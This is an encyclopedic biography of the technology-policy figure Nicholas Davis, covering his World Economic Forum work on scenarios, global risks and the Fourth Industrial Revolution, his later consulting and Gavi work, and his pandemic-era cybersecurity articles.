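# Nicholas Davis: career from the World Economic Forum to the UTS Human Technology Institute

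## Law, investment research and scenario planning, 1997 to 2015

Nicholas Davis trained as a lawyer in Australia and is now Industry Professor of Emerging Technology at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). He co-directs its Human Technology Institute, which works on skills, tools and policy for artificial intelligence and other new technology. Davis practised law in Sydney, directed a research consultancy in Oxford and then spent thirteen years at the World Economic Forum in Geneva, the last four as Head of Society and Innovation. Between the Forum and UTS, he taught, consulted and worked for a vaccine organisation.

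Most public information about Davis's early career comes from short biographies that Davis or an employer supplied. Two of them give most of the dates. One is the World Economic Forum's staff profile, *Nicholas Davis*, from Davis's time as its Head of Europe. The other, also titled *Nicholas Davis*, is a copy of Davis's LinkedIn page from about November 2020 on LittleSis, an online database of links between influential people and organisations.

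### Law in Sydney, investment research in Oxford

Davis earned a Bachelor of Arts and a Bachelor of Laws with honours at the University of Sydney, and the Supreme Court of New South Wales admitted him as a solicitor and barrister. The Forum's profile gives no years for the degrees, but on LinkedIn Davis dated the arts degree from 1997 to 1999 and the law degree from 1997 to 2001. He listed his main interests there as public international law, the legal systems of developing countries, and intellectual property and internet law.

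Davis's first job was at the law firm Windeyer Dibbs. The Forum lists Davis as a commercial lawyer there from 2001 to 2003, but Davis's own page gives 2002 as the start date. Only that page describes the work, which began in the commercial practice group and moved to employment law and industrial relations, with regular appearances before the industrial relations tribunal.

In 2003 Davis became a director of Oxford Investment Research, a consultancy that studied how foreign direct investment affects economic development. Foreign direct investment is money a company puts into a business it controls in another country, such as a factory or a subsidiary. Governments compete for this investment but often do not know which kinds will benefit them, and the firm sold advice on that. By his own account, Davis was a founding director, ran the consulting and research sides, and built a database called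 the International Project Locator, and the firm's clients included Invest Australia and Costa Rica's investment promotion agency. One assignment was a strategy for attracting infrastructure investment to the Gulf, a region he soon worked on again at the Forum.

Davis's Oxford MBA overlapped with the end of this job. He dates the degree to 2005 and 2006 and lists its subjects as finance, strategy and scenario planning. He later became an associate fellow at Oxford's Saïd Business School, according to the school's *Nicholas Davis*.

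### The Forum and its scenarios

Klaus Schwab's World Economic Forum, a not-for-profit foundation since 1971, brings company leaders together with governments, academics and civil society, most visibly at its annual meeting in Davos. It influences people through its meetings, the contacts they make there and its reports, but it cannot make rules or force anyone to act. Much of Davis's work was producing the reports and running the workshops behind them.

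The first method Davis used there was scenario planning, a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write contrasting but plausible accounts of how things could turn out, usually two or three, and then ask how a policy or business plan would fare in each. A single scenario would amount to a forecast, and a dozen would confuse the people using them.

Royal Dutch Shell made scenario planning famous in the 1970s with scenarios about geopolitics and energy markets. Inspired by Shell, the Forum began writing its own in 2004, as Sikken, Davis and colleagues (2008) explained in *The Future of Pensions and Healthcare in a Rapidly Ageing World*. People also brought the method from Shell to the Forum. Another Davis, Ged, spent 30 years at Shell, led its scenarios team and later headed the Forum's Centre for Strategic Insight, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's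 biography *Ged Davis*.

Nicholas Davis joined the World Economic Forum in 2006, in August by his own account, as a Global Leadership Fellow, and took executive courses at several business schools while working there. His early publications were about the Gulf. The Forum published *The Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the World* in October 2007, and Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper, named Davis and a colleague, Chiemi Hayashi, as its co-authors. Some 300 officials, executives, academics and community leaders contributed. The report describes three scenarios for 2025. In Oasis, the Gulf states reform their institutions and draw closer together while the rest of the world turns protectionist. In Sandstorm, the region is unstable and the United States and Iran are in conflict. In The Fertile Gulf, strong demand for energy and an open world economy pay for diversification, with some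 harm to the environment.

Davis and Hayashi applied the same three futures to Bahrain a month later. According to Nanowerk's *World Economic Forum launches scenarios on future of Bahrain* (2007), the study's questions were whether the kingdom could carry out economic and political reform and enforce the rule of law, and whether trouble in the region would upset its internal order. These were blunt questions, given that Bahrain's Economic Development Board hosted the workshops and a bank, Ithmaar, supported the project. Davis was gentler in public, praising Bahrain as an innovator before adding that it was a complex society facing serious competition in a volatile region.

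### A worked example: pensions and healthcare to 2030

The Forum published its pensions report, *The Future of Pensions and Healthcare in a Rapidly Ageing World*, on 23 September 2008. Davis, by then an Associate Director in the Scenario Planning Team, wrote it with Bernd Jan Sikken and Hayashi of the Forum and Heli Olkkonen of Mercer, a pensions and employee benefits consultancy.

In United Nations projections, the share of people aged 60 and over rises from 21% to 32% by 2050 in developed countries, and from 8% to 20% in less-developed countries. Europe had 24 people of retirement age for every 100 of working age in 2007 and would have 48 by 2050. In many public pension systems, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so doubling that ratio roughly doubles the cost to each worker unless something else changes.

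The first of the eight steps in the Forum's procedure is to choose a central question. In this case, the question was what pensions and healthcare might look like in 2030, and what role governments, the private sector and individuals might play. The team then gathered driving forces from expert interviews and workshops: economic growth, returns on investment, inequality, patterns of disease, medical technology, urbanisation, the role of families, and attitudes to retirement.

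The third step, which takes the most thought, is to sort these forces by importance and uncertainty. Ageing mattered more than anything else on the list, but it was hardly uncertain, because the age structure of 2030 was already more or less settled, barring a global pandemic or war. It was therefore a fixed background in every scenario. The differences between scenarios had to come from forces that were both powerful and hard to predict, which scenario planners call critical uncertainties.

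The fourth step combines those uncertainties into frameworks. Sikken and colleagues had experts combine six to eight uncertainties at a time, kept the combinations that seemed most challenging, and then drew a chart to help readers. One axis is the performance of the economy and capital markets, and the other is whether society treats provision for old age as an individual or a collective responsibility. A common shortcut is to start with the chart, crossing two uncertainties and writing a story for each of the four boxes.

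Step five turns the frameworks into stories, which the team told as if looking back from 2030.

- **The Winners and the Rest** takes the form of a magazine article. The downturn of 2008 to 2010 proves short, emerging economies pull the world back to strong growth, and governments collect just enough tax to keep the old pension systems going. Nobody in office wants to touch them, least of all after "grey riots" by French pensioners in 2014. Returns on capital outrun returns on labour, and the rich buy treatments that state health systems cannot afford. When growth falters in the late 2020s, the postponed problem comes back to a far more divided society.
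- **We Are in This Together** is a panel interview on public television. Growth is moderate and investments return less than people had hoped, but leaders and voters make a deliberate effort to rein in inequality and share the cost of old age. They get by on efficiency, innovation and care from families and communities.
- **You Are on Your Own** is an academic paper. A long recession in the early 2010s wrecks public finances. Governments that can neither borrow nor tax enough push the cost of pensions and healthcare onto individuals and companies and keep only a minimum for the very needy. In the Italian version, the state raises the pension age to 70, abolishes it altogether in 2019 and makes health insurance compulsory. The lower middle class fares worst, too well off for state help and too poor to pay the premiums comfortably.

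The three scenarios differ in growth and responsibility, while the number of old people stays much the same in all of them. None combines strong growth with collective responsibility, although most governments would arguably have said they were aiming for that future. It would have been useful to see what could go wrong in it.

The remaining steps are to work out what each future would mean for each group, list possible responses and identify early signs to watch for. Sikken and colleagues describe trade-offs between three aims: keeping the system affordable, covering more of the elderly, and providing decent benefits and care. Interests also conflict, because medical innovation benefits patients and the health industry, but longer lives raise pension costs. Pension options include raising the retirement age in line with life expectancy, bringing more women and older people into work, admitting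 more immigrant workers, enrolling people in savings plans unless they opt out, and issuing longevity bonds, whose payments depend on how long people live. Healthcare options include more prevention, support for informal carers, and insurance that concentrates on expensive, unpredictable risks.

The general advice is to choose strategies flexible enough to work in all three futures. This is sensible but rather thin, because the team did not rank the options or test each one against the three scenarios. It left closer study of the options to a second phase, planned to last until mid-2009. The list also warrants some caution because the project's steering committee included executives from Mercer, Zurich Financial Services, AIG and Fortis, and several of the options are products or services that such firms could sell.

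Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy eight days before publication, and the acknowledgements name two Lehman employees. In the first story, fears about the financial turmoil prove misplaced, while the third describes a deep and lasting slump. Readers were meant to take both seriously, so it would be a mistake to score them as forecasts. It is hard to find out whether any ministry or insurer planned differently as a result.

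### Global Risks 2011

Davis's next large project, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2011*, relied on a survey instead of stories. The Forum has published a *Global Risks* report every year since 2006, as Kristel Van der Elst noted in *Save the date* (2010). Van der Elst, who headed the Forum's strategic risk foresight team, edited the 2011 edition with Davis, the team's deputy head. In a World Economic Forum Q&A (2011), their team defined a global risk as a threat that is worldwide in scope, matters across industries, is uncertain in when and how it will strike, would do great economic or social harm, and needs a response from several parts of society at once.

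The survey covered 37 such risks over a ten-year horizon, and 580 experts answered, according to the World Economic Forum's *New Report Warns Current Global Governance Systems Lack Capacity* (2011). They judged how likely each risk was, how much damage it would do and how closely it was tied to the others. International Business Times reported that the damage was in dollars. The scores reflect the experts' perceptions rather than measured probabilities, so a high score means that informed people were worried.

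The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2011, Sixth Edition* (2011) singles out two risks for their impact and their many connections to other risks. They are economic disparity, within and between countries, and the failure of global governance, meaning institutions and agreements too weak for the problems they face. The report describes a trap in which diverging interests make cooperation both more necessary and harder to achieve. It also identifies three clusters of risks linked to these two. The first covers trade imbalances, government debt and collapsing asset prices. The second covers illicit trade, organised crime, corruption and fragile states. The third covers water, food and energy, for which demand was expected to rise by 30 to 50% in two decades.

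The editors also picked out five risks to watch, including cyber-security, a retreat from globalisation and weapons of mass destruction. They chose these because respondents disagreed widely about them and had little confidence in their own answers, while experts thought the consequences could be severe. "Threats from new technologies", the subject closest to Davis's later work, was one of the 37 risks but appeared in neither the clusters nor the watch list.

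In the Q&A, Davis responded to the objection that disparity should not count as a risk if poorer economies are catching up. He said that some countries still fall behind, and that their troubles spread to neighbours and whole regions. Within countries, he argued, groups whose economic interests diverge lose their sense of solidarity, which leaves a government less able to respond to any other crisis. The team advised tackling causes before symptoms, coordinating responses so that one fix does not worsen another risk, and planning over decades.

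### Head of Europe

The Forum's profile next lists Davis as Director, Head of Constituents and Strategic Initiatives, without dates, and then as Director, Head of Europe, from 2013. Davis himself described the Europe post more fully. He said he held it from May 2013 to May 2015, led the Forum's European strategy and managed the team that handled relations with governments and European Union (EU) bodies. The work mainly concerned innovation, entrepreneurship and competitiveness. LittleSis files his description under *Nicholas Davis has/had a position (WEF Cotact) at European Commission*, which is misleading because Davis dealt with the Commission as a Forum employee.

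*Nine key insights for Europe's next decade* (Davis, 2014) is the clearest statement of the ideas from this period. It presents a Forum report that measures the EU against its own growth strategy, Europe 2020. The EU trailed the United States in all four areas the strategy calls "smart", which concern business conditions, innovation and digital infrastructure. It did better than the United States on access to healthcare, inequality and the environment, though Canada did better still. The sharpest divide was within Europe, between an innovative north and north-west and a lagging south and east. Davis concluded that the same reforms would not suit every country, and that reform would need institutions strong enough to withstand interest groups, because the losses come well before the benefits. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, hosted the report's launch, and its *Europe 2020 Competitiveness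 Report* (2014) lists Davis among the speakers.

A companion project looked at why European start-ups stay small. In a survey of 1,132 entrepreneurs, almost 40% thought conditions in their country were unfavourable for "scaling up", the stage after founding when a firm tries to expand across borders. The World Economic Forum's *Focus, connect and partner to improve conditions for entrepreneurs in Europe* (2014) recommends more collaboration between young firms, large companies and universities. Philipp Rösler, who ran the Forum's regional work, spoke for the project. Davis's own role in it is unclear.

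He did take up the same theme under his own name in *How can Europe become more innovative?* (Davis, 2015), which called partnerships between young and established firms risky and complex, but capable of producing innovation that would not otherwise happen. By the time it appeared in August 2015, he was signing as Head of Society and Innovation, the post in which he would work with Schwab on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", Schwab's name for the present period of converging digital, physical and biological technologies.

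## Head of Society and Innovation at the World Economic Forum, 2015 to 2019

Davis moved directly from the Europe post to become Head of Society and Innovation in May 2015, and held the job until August 2019. Those dates come from his LinkedIn page, and Saïd Business School gives the same years. He sat on the Forum's Executive Committee and reported to Schwab.

Davis ran the team that handled the Forum's relations with international non-governmental organisations, labour leaders and faith leaders, and led its work on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a theme that spanned the whole organisation. As part of that work, he oversaw 14 Global Future Councils, groups of 25 experts each on subjects in technology and innovation, and helped the Global Risks team identify dangers from new technologies. He also led a programme, run with the World Intellectual Property Organization, that gives free help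 with patents and other intellectual property to inventors in developing countries who cannot afford it. According to a biography from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he also managed teams across the information technology, telecoms and media industries.

### Five views of one idea

In Schwab's account, the first industrial revolution brought steam power and mechanised production, the second brought electricity and mass production, and the third brought computers. The fourth builds on computing but extends to physical objects and living bodies. Davis explained the idea in *5 ways of understanding the Fourth Industrial Revolution* in November 2015, two months before Schwab's book on it appeared and a Davos meeting took it as its theme.

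One way to see the Fourth Industrial Revolution is as a wave of economic growth driven by sensors, robots and data analysis. Davis hoped that companies would waste less material if they could track it closely, and that economies could then give up the fossil fuels that every earlier industrial revolution had relied on. He also feared falling prices and mass unemployment.

It can also be seen as a convergence of the digital, physical and human worlds. Davis's example was gene editing. The CRISPR technique made it far more efficient, but interest also grew rapidly because researchers could share information on global platforms and order RNA and sequencing online.

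The third view concerns power. Digital markets give outsized rewards to a few star products and the owners of the platforms that sell them. Countries can fall behind too, and Davis asked what robots and 3D printing would mean for India, where 47% of the population still worked in agriculture. The new tools can help citizens hold governments to account, but can also help governments oppress citizens.

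On work, the fourth view, Davis noted that agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and less than 2% by 2015. He cited an estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from automation within about 20 years. This estimate is not a forecast of job losses. Davis advised teaching more science, technology and design, and valuing empathy, creativity and care for others. *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (World Economic Forum, 2018), which Davis wrote with Schwab, cites milder figures from McKinsey, which estimated that computers could fully take over only 5% of occupations but could do at least 30% of the tasks in close to 60% of jobs.

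The last view matters most for Davis's later work. He wrote that technology is "socially constructed", meaning that people's choices, habits and values help determine which technologies exist and what they do. The choice of words therefore matters, because "revolution" and "wave" suggest an outside force that people can only endure. Davis thought it would be a shame if that story prevailed. He acknowledged that people do not all have an equal say, since the companies behind the big platforms and the governments that can block or permit a technology hold much of the power.

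This fits poorly with the rest of the article, in which Davis calls his subject a revolution, first describes it as a wave and, when discussing power, says the coming shifts are inevitable. He kept the name but spent the next four years insisting that the changes involved choice.

### Who might lose

Davis set out the dangers more fully in *What is the fourth industrial revolution?* (Davis, 2019), which in fact dates from the January 2016 Davos meeting. He grouped them under inequality, security and identity.

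The section on inequality is the most detailed. New industries seemed to be creating fewer jobs than before. By Frey's calculations, industries that had not existed in 2000 employed only 0.5% of the American workforce, whereas new industries had accounted for about 8.2% of new jobs in the 1980s and 4.4% in the 1990s. The comparison is rough because the figures, as Davis quotes them, measure slightly different things. Automation had mostly affected men in manufacturing and construction, but artificial intelligence could now affect jobs in call centres, shops and offices, where many women work. Robots might also let companies move factories back from poor countries that had only begun to industrialise.

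On security, Davis worried that drones, biological weapons and other lethal technologies were becoming available to small groups as well as states, which makes treaties harder to agree on. On identity, he noted that social media can narrow the news people see, and that altering human genes could create new kinds of class conflict.

In interviews, Davis often spoke about people whom the technology debate leaves out. He told Casillas (2016), in *The fourth industrial revolution is here*, that more than four billion people had no internet access and had yet to experience even the digital revolution. He wanted them to design technology as well as use it. In Tech Wire Asia's *The New Luddites*, a 2017 interview, he defended the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century. He said they had no objection to machines themselves, only to factory owners who used them as an excuse to cut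 wages and take away workers' power. He thought a modern Luddite movement could do some good if it pressed for better social protection, particularly for people in insecure work. He also wanted society to reward care and volunteering without turning them into paid transactions.

### The 2018 book

The Forum released *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution* on 18 January 2018, five days before that year's Davos meeting. It was a sequel to the book in which Schwab had announced the revolution, and was meant to help leaders and citizens influence it.

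Schwab and Davis argue that people shape technologies through investment, design and regulation, and that the technologies then shape what people want and do. They reject the common views that technology develops by its own logic and people must adapt, and that it is a neutral tool, good or bad depending on the user. But Schwab's preface calls the revolution's course "entirely within our power", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that technologies also shape people.

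They name three challenges: sharing the benefits fairly, limiting harm to third parties and the environment, and keeping people in charge. Their examples of harm include driverless cars that worsen traffic jams, quantum computers that break existing encryption, and an artificial general intelligence whose goals clash with human life.

The second part of the book covers twelve groups of technologies. New forms of computing, blockchain and the internet of things extend digital systems. Artificial intelligence and robotics, advanced materials, and 3D printing change the physical world. Biotechnology, neurotechnology, and virtual and augmented reality alter human beings or their experience. The other three groups are energy technology, geoengineering and space technology.

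Four principles connect all this. Davis restated them a year later in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Philbeck and Davis, 2019), written with Thomas Philbeck, a philosopher of technology at the Forum. They wrote for readers in international relations and made some of the points more sharply.

- **Focus on systems, not single technologies.** What matters is how well healthcare or transport works as a whole, and a new technology can improve it or make it worse.
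- **Empower people.** Technology should give citizens more choice and control. Philbeck and Davis add that businesses built on manipulating behaviour at scale conflict with individual liberty and national sovereignty.
- **Choose by design, not by default.** Standards, laws and business models are easiest to change while they are new, so governments, companies and interest groups should settle them together and early.
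- **Treat values as a feature.** Every technology carries some of its designers' values and biases, so ethics belongs in each stage of development and should not wait until someone is hurt.

The first principle creates a practical problem, because nobody can govern a system without knowing something about the technologies in it. Philbeck and Davis's answer is "minimum viable understanding", the least a decision-maker must know about a technology to make good decisions about it. The book uses nearly the same phrase, "minimum viable appreciation", to mean enough knowledge to see where a technology fits, question experts and test ideas. Its technology chapters are short introductions meant to provide that much. One chapter is very little for an official regulating gene editing, but it is probably realistic for a minister or company director dealing with all twelve subjects.

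### Who wrote what

*Fourth Industrial Revolution Book Calls for Urgent Upgrade* (2018), the World Economic Forum's press release for the book's launch, describes it as a new book by Schwab, attributes the argument to him throughout, and names Davis as co-author near the end. The title page of the German edition, *Die Zukunft der Vierten Industriellen Revolution* (Schwab and Davis, 2021), credits Schwab "mit" (with) Davis. The blurb on Penguin's page for the British edition, *Shaping the Future of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, mentions only Schwab.

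In the book's preface, Schwab thanks "my co-author Nicholas Davis" and Philbeck for work that was "absolutely essential", but the list of contributors credits Davis only for a short insert on cyber risks, which he wrote with two colleagues. The list credits Philbeck and outside contributors for the chapter on values, Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen of the Forum for the chapter on who gets a say, and mostly outside experts for the technology chapters. It names nobody for the two opening chapters or the conclusion, which contain the four principles and the advice on governance.

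Nobody outside the Forum can confidently divide the text between Schwab, Davis and Philbeck. Schwab and Davis, the two named authors, presumably wrote those parts, and Davis seems likely to have contributed because the same principles and almost the same phrase reappear in the 2019 article. But Philbeck co-wrote that article too, and according to the acknowledgements he helped craft the book's narrative.

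### Systems leadership and agile governance

Schwab and Davis group the book's practical advice under "systems leadership", which means agreeing on a shared aim with everyone a system affects, and then changing how the system delivers its benefits and who receives them. They divide it into leadership on technology, governance and values.

The book's main advice to companies is to experiment, as a Japanese farmer did by using Google's machine-learning software to sort cucumbers. It also recommends that companies write their own rules for new technology, a subject Davis returned to at the Human Technology Institute. Its advice to individuals is to try the technologies and "be political" about them as voters, consumers and members of civil society organisations.

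Governments would have to change the most under the World Economic Forum's proposal, which it called agile governance after the Agile Manifesto, a statement of principles by software developers who preferred frequent revision to a fixed plan. The Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018) defines it as policymaking that is "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable" and no longer the work of governments alone. Officials would try a rule on a small scale, watch the results and revise it, with companies and civil society involved throughout.

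*How governance is changing in the 4IR* (Elmi and Davis, 2018) gave existing examples of changes in governance. Denmark had set up MindLab, one of the first government policy labs, in 2002. Sweden allowed tests of driverless vehicles in Gothenburg under a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try a product under special rules. The CrowdLaw platform let the public contribute to legislation. The book added a more radical proposal from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in which private regulators compete to meet goals that society sets.

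Elmi and Davis were fairer to governments than much writing of this kind. Some of a government's complexity exists because it has to serve and protect a whole population, although companies often complain that officials are slow and stifle innovation. According to the book, too, slow deliberation is sometimes the right choice, and rigour and representation should not be sacrificed for speed.

A harder problem is that agile governance gives companies a larger part in writing the rules that bind them. One of Elmi and Davis's examples of useful self-regulation is the Partnership on AI, an industry consortium that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook and IBM announced in 2016. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained of "antiquated laws" in his foreword to the book. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have. But a union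 or a patients' group cannot match the time and staff that Microsoft can devote to a consultation, and an open invitation to take part does little to correct that.

The Forum acted on the idea by opening a Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco in March 2017 to test new approaches to regulation with governments and companies. In 2020, after Davis had left, the Forum turned the 2018 paper into a guide for regulators, *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, urging them to replace "regulate-and-forget" with "adapt-and-learn".

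### The critics and the reply

An early complaint was that the Forum had ignored people already working on these problems. Andrew Maynard, a scholar of risk and innovation, reviewed Schwab's first book for The Conversation in *The fourth industrial revolution* and found the book "blissfully unaware" of decades of research. He named responsible innovation, which builds ethical and social questions into research from the start, and anticipatory governance, which prepares institutions for a technology before it arrives. Maynard still thought the book worth reading because it would reach leaders who had never heard of this work.

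Davis accepted the point. He cited Maynard and recommended both approaches in his January 2016 article, and the 2018 book lists them among the models governments should try.

In a review of the sequel, *Shaping the Future of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Abhishek (2020) of Jawaharlal Nehru University in India praised its clear explanations and emphasis on responsibility. But he found that it left out the politics that allow inequality to grow, and what anyone could do about them. He also objected that the book invites everyone to help shape technology without identifying where and how lay people could do so.

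The first criticism is largely fair. The conclusion lists eight questions for leaders to consider, starting with how to make the revolution reduce inequality within countries, but does not answer that question. The second criticism is a little harsh, given the policy labs and CrowdLaw, although these let people contribute views without obliging anyone to act on them. Betty Sue Flowers reached a similar verdict in *Technology and Humanity in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. She found no new wisdom on how to align technology with human values, and doubted in passing that common human values exist, but she thought the overview of the technologies was well structured.

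Other observers questioned whether there was a fourth revolution or only more of the third. Schwab and Davis reply that the internet runs on electricity, but nobody would now describe it as just a use of the electricity network, because it created kinds of business that nobody could have imagined beforehand. Similarly, they expect people to stop thinking of learning algorithms as just a use of computers. The analogy explains the claim well but cannot prove it, since it depends on effects that mostly lay in the future. The book's own rough chart of human development since 1750 also attributes the largest share of the gains in rich countries to the second revolution, with its electricity, sanitation and artificial fertiliser, so the fourth has a very high standard to meet.

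Philbeck and Davis also had to distinguish the idea from "Industry 4.0", a German initiative of 2011 to 2015 that people often confuse with it. Industry 4.0 is about using digital technology in manufacturing to connect machines, reorganise factories and raise productivity. Philbeck and Davis treat it as one part of a larger change that also affects politics, identity and the human body. This wider scope makes the concept more interesting but harder to test, because almost any social change since about 2010 could count as evidence for it.

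In reply to such doubts, they concede that the term and the concept are "not especially academic", and leave it to historians and anthropologists to decide how to divide up the past. They call their four principles "deliberately normative", and describe the concept as a tool for thinking about technology and getting people to act together. They care less about defining it further than about influencing what happens.

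That is a reasonable defence of a slogan, and the slogan did well by that standard. Flowers noted that governments and international bodies had adopted the phrase, and that the Forum was setting up centres in the United States, Japan, India and China. But Philbeck and Davis also make factual claims, such as that industrial revolutions are step changes in how people and technology interact, and a slogan can be useful even if it rests on a doubtful reading of history. It is also much easier to count centres and conferences than to find a law or product that turned out better because of them.

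## Thunderbird, consulting and vaccine work after 2019

Davis left the Forum in August 2019. The next month he became a professor at Thunderbird, an American business school, and managing director of a small Geneva consultancy. In June 2020 he also began advising the vaccine organisation Gavi. He held all three jobs at once, along with several visiting and honorary posts. It is unclear why he left the Forum or how he divided his time.

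### Professor of practice at Thunderbird

Thunderbird School of Global Management, an international business school at Arizona State University, made Davis a professor of practice. Universities give this post for professional experience instead of a research record. Under one Arizona State University faculty policy, such professors need a high-profile career of at least a decade in industry. They typically spend half their time teaching, or two to three courses a semester. Davis may well have taught less, since he gave his location as Geneva and had a company to run there.

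On his LinkedIn page, as copied by LittleSis, Davis described his research focus as the ethics and governance of emerging technologies. He also worked with the dean to support Thunderbird's reputation for innovation.

*Faculty Highlights*, in the spring 2020 magazine of Thunderbird School of Global Management, lists 15 new professors of practice. They included Anne-Marie Slaughter, head of the think tank New America, who was to teach a course on networks, and specialists in smart cities, supply chains, national security and scenario planning. The school listed Davis's fields as the Fourth Industrial Revolution, innovation, agile governance, sustainable development and human-centred technology.

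That list closely resembled his work at the Forum. Thunderbird had also set up an initiative on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, led by two other recent recruits, Mark Esposito and Landry Signé. Esposito was one of the Forum's global experts and Signé was one of its Young Global Leaders. Both later wrote with Davis.

According to a speaker biography from the MERIT Summit, Davis had also recently taught at Oxford, Swinburne University of Technology and the University of New South Wales. He taught systems leadership, the governance of artificial intelligence, the future of work and how organisations change in the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

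### SWIFT Partners

The consultancy's full name is Swiss Foresight and Technology Partners, according to Carnegie Council's *Tom Philbeck*. It is unrelated to the SWIFT network that banks use for payments. Its official purpose is to provide services, advice and training in technology foresight and strategy, particularly to senior leaders. Foresight is a field that includes scenario planning.

Davis set up SWIFT Partners before he left the Forum. Moneyhouse's *SWIFT Partners Sàrl*, a Swiss company-data page, gives 16 November 2018 as the date the firm entered the Geneva commercial register, while LittleSis' *SWIFT Partners Sàrl* gives 13 November. Davis was its president, partner and manager from 21 November, nine months before his last day at the Forum. He dated his job at the firm from September 2019, so it may have done little until then.

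Davis wrote that the clients included major technology firms, global non-governmental organisations, universities and governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He did not name them, which makes the work hard to assess. Thomas Philbeck, his former colleague and co-author at the Forum, also became a managing director and still runs the firm. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Dr Thomas Philbeck* describes the firm as an advisory group focused on strategic foresight and collective intelligence.

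It was a small business, with capital of 20,000 Swiss francs divided into 200 shares. Davis owned 66 shares and kept them well into his time at UTS. The Swiss official gazette announced on 9 September 2025 that he had transferred his shares to the other two partners and was no longer a partner or manager.

### Gavi and the hidden costs of technology

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, helps poorer countries obtain and deliver vaccines. As its Special Advisor for Innovation, Davis worked on new products, practices and services that could bring vaccines to more people, especially in communities that health services miss. He joined a few months into the pandemic, when Gavi was also working out how to finance and distribute Covid-19 vaccines through the international COVAX scheme.

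Davis wrote on LinkedIn that he supported Gavi's efforts, but in a speech at UTS in October 2022 he said he had been working with Gavi to lead its innovation strategy. It is unclear when his role there ended.

In the speech, Davis (2022) said the aim was to use promising technologies, including AI, to get Covid-19 vaccines quickly to more than two billion people who could not otherwise obtain or afford them. Competing with rich countries for supplies was already hard, he said, and many of the technologies that he and his colleagues helped local organisations evaluate had hidden drawbacks: unverified claims of accuracy, unrealistic infrastructure requirements, vendor lock-in, data leaks and possible abuse by the authorities.

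A trial on site before signing a contract would show whether accuracy figures from a well-equipped hospital hold in a rural clinic, and whether the system needs steadier electricity or a faster connection than the clinic has. Vendor lock-in, which makes it expensive to change supplier, appears later, when the records are in one company's format and the staff know only its software. A good contract can limit this, but a ministry in a hurry during a pandemic is in a poor position to negotiate one.

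Leaks and abuse can happen even when the technology works perfectly, so better accuracy testing does not prevent them. A reliable register of who has been vaccinated and where they live, for example, is useful to a health service but also to a government that wants to find people.

Davis concluded that the benefits of innovation tend to go to the well-off, while vulnerable people bear more than their share of the risks. He listed the five harms in a single sentence without naming a product, supplier or country, so readers can't tell how often each occurred. He also had a reason to stress the problem, because he was launching the Human Technology Institute, which he said existed to challenge this unfairness. Still, the list is more practical than most of what he wrote at the Forum. The 2018 book told leaders to judge whole systems instead of single technologies, and the list gives them five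 specific things to check.

### Visiting and honorary posts

Davis also held several academic affiliations, most of them without published dates. The table compares them with *Professor Nicholas Davis*, a 2026 speaker biography from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

| Institution | Post | Dates known | In the 2026 biography? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saïd Business School, Oxford | Associate fellow | None | Yes |
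| Geneva Centre for Security Policy | Associate fellow | Held by March 2020 | Yes |
| Australian National University | Visiting fellow, School of Cybernetics | None, but only UTS-era biographies list it | Yes |
| University College London (UCL) | Visiting professor, Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy | Held by March 2020 | No |
| Swinburne University of Technology | Adjunct professor, Social Innovation Research Institute | None | No |
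| Carnegie Council | Adviser to its AI and Equality Initiative | None, but the Council calls him a former member | No |

An undated biography from the Responsible Investment Association Australasia, *Professor Nicholas Davis*, lists the same three remaining posts. Other biographies from his years at UTS differ on whether he still held the UCL post. HCSS, a Dutch security think tank, lists it as current, while Startup Daily lists both the UCL and Swinburne posts as past.

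It is unclear whether Davis still works at Thunderbird. Arizona State's expert directory lists him as a professor of practice, and AICD's *Professor Nicholas Davis*, an undated page from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, says he holds the post concurrently with the one at UTS. Biographies from ASPI, the investment association and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy do not mention Thunderbird, though a short biography can omit a current post. The Arizona State page is also weak evidence, because it calls Davis a managing partner of SWIFT, a role he had left by September 2025.

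### The "cyber pandemic"

Davis's first publications of the pandemic were about computer security. In March 2020 he and Algirde Pipikaite, who worked on governance and policy at the Forum, published *Why cybersecurity matters more than ever during the coronavirus pandemic?* (Pipikaite and Davis, 2020). They warned that people now depended on the internet for almost everything and that frightened people click on things they shouldn't. Criminals had already hidden malicious software in a map of coronavirus cases. The article's ordinary but sound advice was to use a long, different password for each account, check where software comes from and install updates.

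In June, Davis (2020) argued in a more ambitious article, *What the COVID-19 pandemic teaches us about cybersecurity*, that a "cyber pandemic" was probably as inevitable as another disease pandemic. The article's page names only Davis, but a World Economic Forum listing also credits Pipikaite.

They imagined an attack that spreads by itself through a "zero-day", a weakness that has no patch yet, in software that much of the world uses. Without social distancing, each person with Covid-19 infected two or three others, while estimates for cyberattacks were 27 or more. Using a lower figure of 20, they calculated that an attack through an app with two billion users might reach over a billion devices in five days. The growth is plausible on paper, since seven rounds of infection at that rate produce 1.28 billion new cases, but it assumes that the attack keeps finding new devices at the same rate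 even after half of all the devices are infected.

They then based the attack's effects on the symptoms of the disease. About 30% of infected devices would seem fine while spreading the infection, half would run badly, 15% would lose all their data and 5% would never work again. This is the weakest step, because a virus's effects on the body can't be used to predict the effects of malicious software, which depend on what its author designed it to do.

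To stop the spread, people would have to disconnect every vulnerable device. A three-week shutdown of the internet, at more than $50 billion a day, would cost over $1 trillion. Davis and Pipikaite said the economic damage would match or exceed that of Covid-19, but their figure was only a little over 1% of the world's annual output, which is less than the pandemic cost.

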